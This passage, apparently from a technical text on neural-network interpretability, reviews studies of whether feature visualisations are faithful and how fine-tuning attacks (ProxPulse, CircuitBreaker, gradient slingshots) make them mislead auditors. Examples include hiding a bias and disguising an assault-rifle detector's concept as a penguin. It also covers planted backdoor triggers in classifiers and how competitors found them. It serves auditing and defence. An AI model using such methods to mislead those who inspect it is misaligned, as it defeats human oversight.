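Few networks contain a circuit like this, so Geirhos and colleagues also looked for a similar separation in an unaltered GoogLeNet. If an image generated for "cat" is faithful, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. The researchers generated ten images for each of ten random classes, using Olah and colleagues' 2017 method. At each layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations for a generated image and those for photographs of the same class.

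The results were scaled so that, on average, two photographs of the same class score 1 and two of different classes score 0. For example, if the average correlation were 0.5 for same-class pairs and 0.3 for different-class pairs, a generated image with a correlation of 0.34 would score (0.34 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3), or 0.2.

The generated images scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third. Where the score was near 0, an image generated for "cat" was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of an aeroplane is. Low scores in the earliest layers may not matter much, since a useful picture of a cat could have unusual colours or edges. But the scores were also low in layers that respond to parts of objects, where a good picture of a cat should resemble a photograph of one.

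Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar image would score poorly by computing the same baselines for two other collections of photographs, one of which contained none of the network's classes. Two photographs of the same class in these collections still had more similar activations than a generated image and a photograph did, except in the last few layers, so an ordinary change of dataset is not enough to explain the generated images' low scores.

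Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations don't explain how networks process natural images. This conclusion is broader than their experiment, which covers one visualisation method and the class units of one network. Newer methods may do better, but a good score would be weaker evidence that VITAL is faithful, because VITAL is designed to match the activations of real images.

The test also misses some errors. If a unit responds only to fur, a realistic image of a dog generated for that unit would still pass, because it would follow much the same path through the model as photographs of dogs do.

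### What a maximum can guarantee

A better search would not remove every problem, because functions with the same maximum can differ everywhere else. Geirhos and colleagues formalised this for functions whose inputs and outputs all lie between 0 and 1. They assume a perfect visualisation, which gives the exact inputs with the highest and lowest activations and both activation values. Someone then uses this information however they like to predict the activation for other inputs.

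Predicting the midpoint between the lowest and highest values never gives an error of more than half the range. For many kinds of function, no method can guarantee anything better. Consider two functions of one variable:

- One stays at 0 until x = ½, then rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 1.
- The other rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 at x = ½, then stays at 1.

Two units can both have a minimum activation of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, but at x = ½ one can have an activation of 0 and the other 1. Any prediction of the activation at ½ based on the visualisation must then be wrong by at least ½ for one of them. The visualisation doesn't even show whether the activation at ½ is closer to the minimum or the maximum.

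The result depends on what the researcher already knows about the function:

| Known property | Does the visualisation guarantee a good prediction? |
|---|---|
| It is a neural network, even one trained to minimise its average error | No |
| It consists of linear pieces | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No |
| It is convex (never above a straight line between two of its points) | No, the error can be at least a quarter of the range |
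| Its slope has a known limit | Only partly, if the limit is low |
| It is linear in several inputs | Not in general |
| It is linear in one input, or constant | Yes, exactly |

The result for linear functions differs from the earlier example, where maximising a linear unit recovered its weights, because the inputs are limited differently. If every input lies between 0 and 1, then 6x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 6x₂ both have a maximum of 7 at (1, 1) and a minimum of 0 at (0, 0), even though their values at (1, 0) are 6 and 1. If the search instead fixes the length of x, the two maxima point along (6, 1) and (1, 6), so the functions can be distinguished. Geirhos and colleagues also note that penalties in the search could make linear functions recoverable.

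The theorem concerns the worst case. For each function that someone predicts well, there is another with the same visualisation that they would predict badly, but training may rarely produce such functions. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often it does. They also point out that the argument extends to dataset examples, because two functions can agree on their top few inputs and differ elsewhere. The theorem rules out a guarantee that a visualisation will let people predict a function well, but is compatible with the finding that people predict activations better than chance after seeing generated images.

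If simpler functions are easier to understand from their maxima, people should more easily interpret units that are closer to linear. Geirhos and colleagues found limited support for this in 84 GoogLeNet units. People tended to find a unit easier to interpret when the gradient turned less at the beginning of the search, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle of the turn and interpretability. A second measure, based on how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, showed no such relationship.

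### Fine-tuning a model to mislead

Anyone who inspects the architecture could notice an added circuit. Fine-tuning is harder to spot because it changes only the weights. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned AlexNet to change which photographs most activate its channels while keeping its outputs the same.

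One attack lowered the activations of the ten strongest photographs for every channel in the last convolutional layer, so that other photographs took their places. Another pushed photographs of goldfish to the top of many channels' rankings. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, to between 56.2% and 56.3%. The generated images hardly changed. One channel still produced a cat even though most of its top photographs showed goldfish. After the goldfish attack, the ranking of photographs had an average correlation of 0.65 with the original ranking, so much of the channels' behaviour had survived, and a researcher who looked beyond the top ten could have seen this.

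They also used fine-tuning to hide a bias. The photographs that most strongly activated 200 neurons related to people became more balanced between men and women, but the model's bias barely changed. Its accuracy on baseball players differed by 77 percentage points between men and women before the fine-tuning and by 73 afterwards.

#### Changing photographs and generated images together

A researcher could detect these attacks by comparing the top photographs with the generated images. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024), Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky therefore changed both at once. Their attack, ProxPulse, raises the activations of all images within a small distance of a chosen photograph. This creates a region of high activation, which gradient ascent can find more easily than a single point. After the attack on AlexNet's last convolutional layer, most of the layer's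 channels had nearly the same generated image, and the model's accuracy was 56.0%.

After the attack on that layer, its channels' ranking of photographs had a correlation of 0.75 with their original ranking, so the new images were misleading about much of the channels' behaviour. Attacking the layer before it gave a correlation of −0.28. Those channels had changed what they respond to, so a change in their images was partly justified. An attack shows that generated images are unreliable only to the extent that the unit's ordinary behaviour stays the same.

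Nanfack and colleagues found a partial way to detect ProxPulse. For one channel, they kept only the 30% of the weights that contributed most to its activation, which largely restored its original generated image. They then designed a second attack, CircuitBreaker, which also changes which weights appear to contribute most. It altered circuits of connected channels with little effect on accuracy, but worked less well when they attacked several circuits at once. They left a defence against it to future work.

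#### Gradient slingshots

Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, take advantage of the fact that searches usually start from a known kind of noise. They fine-tune the model so that the gradient points towards a chosen image everywhere along the route from this noise. If q is the current image and q* the chosen one, the gradient becomes

γ(q* − q),

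where γ sets its strength. With a step size η, each update covers a fraction ηγ of the remaining distance. If ηγ is 0.1, the distance after 50 steps is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of what it was at the start. A second term in the fine-tuning preserves the activations on real photographs.

The weights given to these two terms determine how much accuracy the model loses in the attack. Bareeva and colleagues tried to make the image generated for the "wolf spider" unit of a ResNet-50 show a Dalmatian holding a tennis ball. With little weight on the manipulation, accuracy stayed at about 76.1% but the image didn't change. With more weight, the image gained the dog's eyes and fur pattern and the ball's green colour, and accuracy fell to 75.1%. An even stronger manipulation reduced accuracy to 71.5% without clearly improving the result. The attack worked better on larger models, which can store the extra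 behaviour with less loss of accuracy.

A more worrying example is a weapon detector, built on top of CLIP, that was trained to classify assault rifles as harmless. A faithful image of CLIP's "assault rifle" direction could have helped an auditor discover this. After the attack, maximising that direction produced an image of a penguin, although the direction still perfectly distinguished photographs of rifles from other photographs. The detector recognised 98.0% of other weapons, compared with 99.3% before the attack.

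Their proposed defence is to look at the real photographs that activate the target most. Judging by the overlap between the top 100 before and after the attack, about 91 photographs stayed the same for the rifle direction and 72 for the spider unit. Even an auditor without access to the original model would be suspicious if the top photographs showed rifles and the generated image showed a penguin. The defence only works if the auditor has photographs of whatever the attacker wants to hide. It could also fail against ProxPulse, which changes the top photographs too.

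### Planted triggers in image classifiers

These attacks show that visualisations can mislead, but not how often they help someone to find a real fault. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested this with faults whose causes they knew. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 so that 12 triggers caused specific errors:

| Type of trigger | Examples | How often the trigger worked |
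|---|---|---|
| A patch pasted into the image | A smiley face makes any image a "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| A style applied to the whole image | Elephant skin makes any image "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| An object that occurs naturally | A fork makes any image a "cicada" | 31–43% |

Half of the patches and styles worked only on images of a particular class. For example, a green star made the model label a wallet "orangutan" but was not supposed to affect other objects. To plant a patch or style, Casper and colleagues altered one in 3,000 of the relevant training images and changed its label. For natural objects, they changed only the labels of images that already contained the object. Overall accuracy on normal images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

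They then compared seven existing ways of generating images and two new ones, none of which had access to examples of the triggers. They generated 100 images per trigger with each method, kept the ten with the best scores, and showed these to 100 people, who had to choose the trigger from eight options. With the best method, people chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Allowing for lucky guesses, they recognised the trigger in about 42% of cases, since 0.42 + 0.58/8 is 0.49.

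The most successful existing method adjusts the latent code of an image generator to produce a patch that causes a chosen error when pasted into many different photographs. This addresses a weakness of ordinary class images, which only have to produce a high output by themselves. A patch that works across many backgrounds is more likely to contain the cause of the error.

Casper and colleagues gave 16 attribution methods the easier task of locating a patch in images that already contained it, and most struggled to do better than a simple edge detector.

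#### Results of the 2024 competition

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report what happened when other researchers tried to improve on these results. Yun's team set a new record on the 12 known triggers by training an image generator to produce patches that caused the error without resembling the output class. Researchers could also try to identify four secret triggers, all natural objects, by any means. The column headings give the wrong class that each one caused, with the trigger in brackets:

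| Entrant | Lawn mower (spoon) | Drum (carrot) | Coho salmon (chair) | Punching bag (potted plant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun's team | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| Nicolson | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Moore's team | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| Nguyen | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

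Several wrong answers resemble the output class or are associated with it, such as a barrel for a drum or boxing gloves for a punching bag. They may reflect what the network learned about the class before the trigger was planted. Tagade and Rumbelow found a similar problem with their own method, which maximises a class with very weak priors. The strongest natural features of the class tended to hide the subtler trigger, even after they replaced the logit with a cosine similarity. A search for the maximum can therefore miss a real cause when another cause is stronger.

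Nicolson identified all four triggers without generating any images. His method, TextCAVs, uses CLIP to turn words into concept vectors, then measures how sensitive each class is to each concept. It ranks concepts by how much this sensitivity differs between the altered network and an ordinary one. Yun's team also used an ordinary network for comparison. Such comparisons help to remove normal features of the class, but someone looking for an unknown fault may not have a clean network.

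No method reliably helped people identify the style triggers. Casper and colleagues suggest that current techniques may be poorly suited to styles, or that crowdworkers may find these triggers too hard to recognise. Planted triggers tend to produce strong associations, so the success rates may overstate how well the methods would find faults that arise in ordinary training.

### What activates a unit and what it causes

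The trigger tests use class outputs as targets, so a successful patch has a known effect on the model's decision. But an accurate description of what activates a unit inside the network may reveal little about the unit's effect on the model. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes this difference for sparse autoencoder latents. The encoder's weights determine when a latent becomes active, while the decoder's weights determine what it adds to the model's activations.

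Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found a latent in Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct whose effect when steered appeared not to match the texts that activated it. The texts that activated it most contained chatbot-like statements about being an AI, so its natural label was "AI self-disclaimer". A text search for this latent would probably return similar statements. Without steering, the model included a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Steering strongly in the latent's direction reduced this rate to 0%, although the label might suggest an increase. At half that strength, some answers instead adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher.

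Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore recommend testing a grid of conditions instead of steering one latent at one strength. The columns are different positive and negative strengths. The rows are a single latent, several latents together, and random directions that disturb the activations by the same amount.

Testing latents one at a time missed an effect that appeared when three related latents were suppressed together. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three removed many of the important words, and a strict test found placeholder text in 7 of 72 answers. Random directions of matched size produced such text in only 6 of 2,400 answers, so the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the damage.

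The change to a philosophical voice is less certain. Only a minority of those answers were fully coherent, and a search through the 50 highest-ranked Qwen latents found no other clear case. A similar change in Gemma-2-2B was clearer. The strongest steering also changes the activations a lot, so, like an extreme generated input, it may not reflect normal use.

Setting a latent to zero is a milder test, since most latents are zero on most inputs. Liu and Deng did this in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using latents whose decoder weights pointed clearly towards particular words. The logit of the expected word typically changed by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model. When they instead removed other latents that were active at the same position and similar in size, the typical change was 0.02 to 0.13. This is good evidence that the decoder weights predicted a real effect, though only for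 latents connected with specific words.

### A procedure for checking a generated input

Suppose that a search for a unit in an image classifier produces a furry dog. The following checks, in order, test different explanations for the picture:

1. **Repeat the search from several starts.** If the dog appears only once, it may be an accident of the starting noise or a local maximum. Repeating the search with a different prior also tests whether the prior supplied the dog. Consistent results don't rule out manipulation, because the images in the rifle example stayed close to the penguin across 100 searches.

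2. **Compare the picture with dataset examples across the activation range.** The researcher looks at photographs with high, moderate and low activations, and checks where the generated image would fall among them. If none of the photographs that activate the unit show dogs or fur, the picture probably comes from a spike outside normal use. Moderate activations can reveal a second concept that the maximum hides, or a channel whose top photographs someone has replaced. But if fur and dogs always occur together, the photographs can't show which of them matters.

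3. **Edit the suspected concept in and out of real inputs.** The researcher adds fur to a cushion and removes it from a dog, then measures the activation each time. If the activation follows the fur and stays the same when the dog's shape changes, the shape is not what the unit responds to. Unrelated edits of similar size show whether the unit simply reacts to any editing.

4. **Compare internal paths.** At each earlier layer, the researcher compares the generated image's activations with those of real images that activate the unit strongly. Pairs of such images and pairs of unrelated ones provide the two baselines. A score near that of unrelated images suggests that the picture reaches the unit by a different route, as in the fooling circuit. A high score makes this less likely, but it can't replace the editing test, because a realistic dog could score well even if the unit responds only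 to fur.

5. **Intervene on the unit.** The researcher sets its activation to zero on real photographs and compares the change in the output with the effect of removing a similar unit. If the probability of "dog" falls much more than it does for the other unit, the unit contributes to that decision. If nothing changes, the unit may be unimportant for these photographs or other units may compensate for it. Removing related units together can distinguish these cases.
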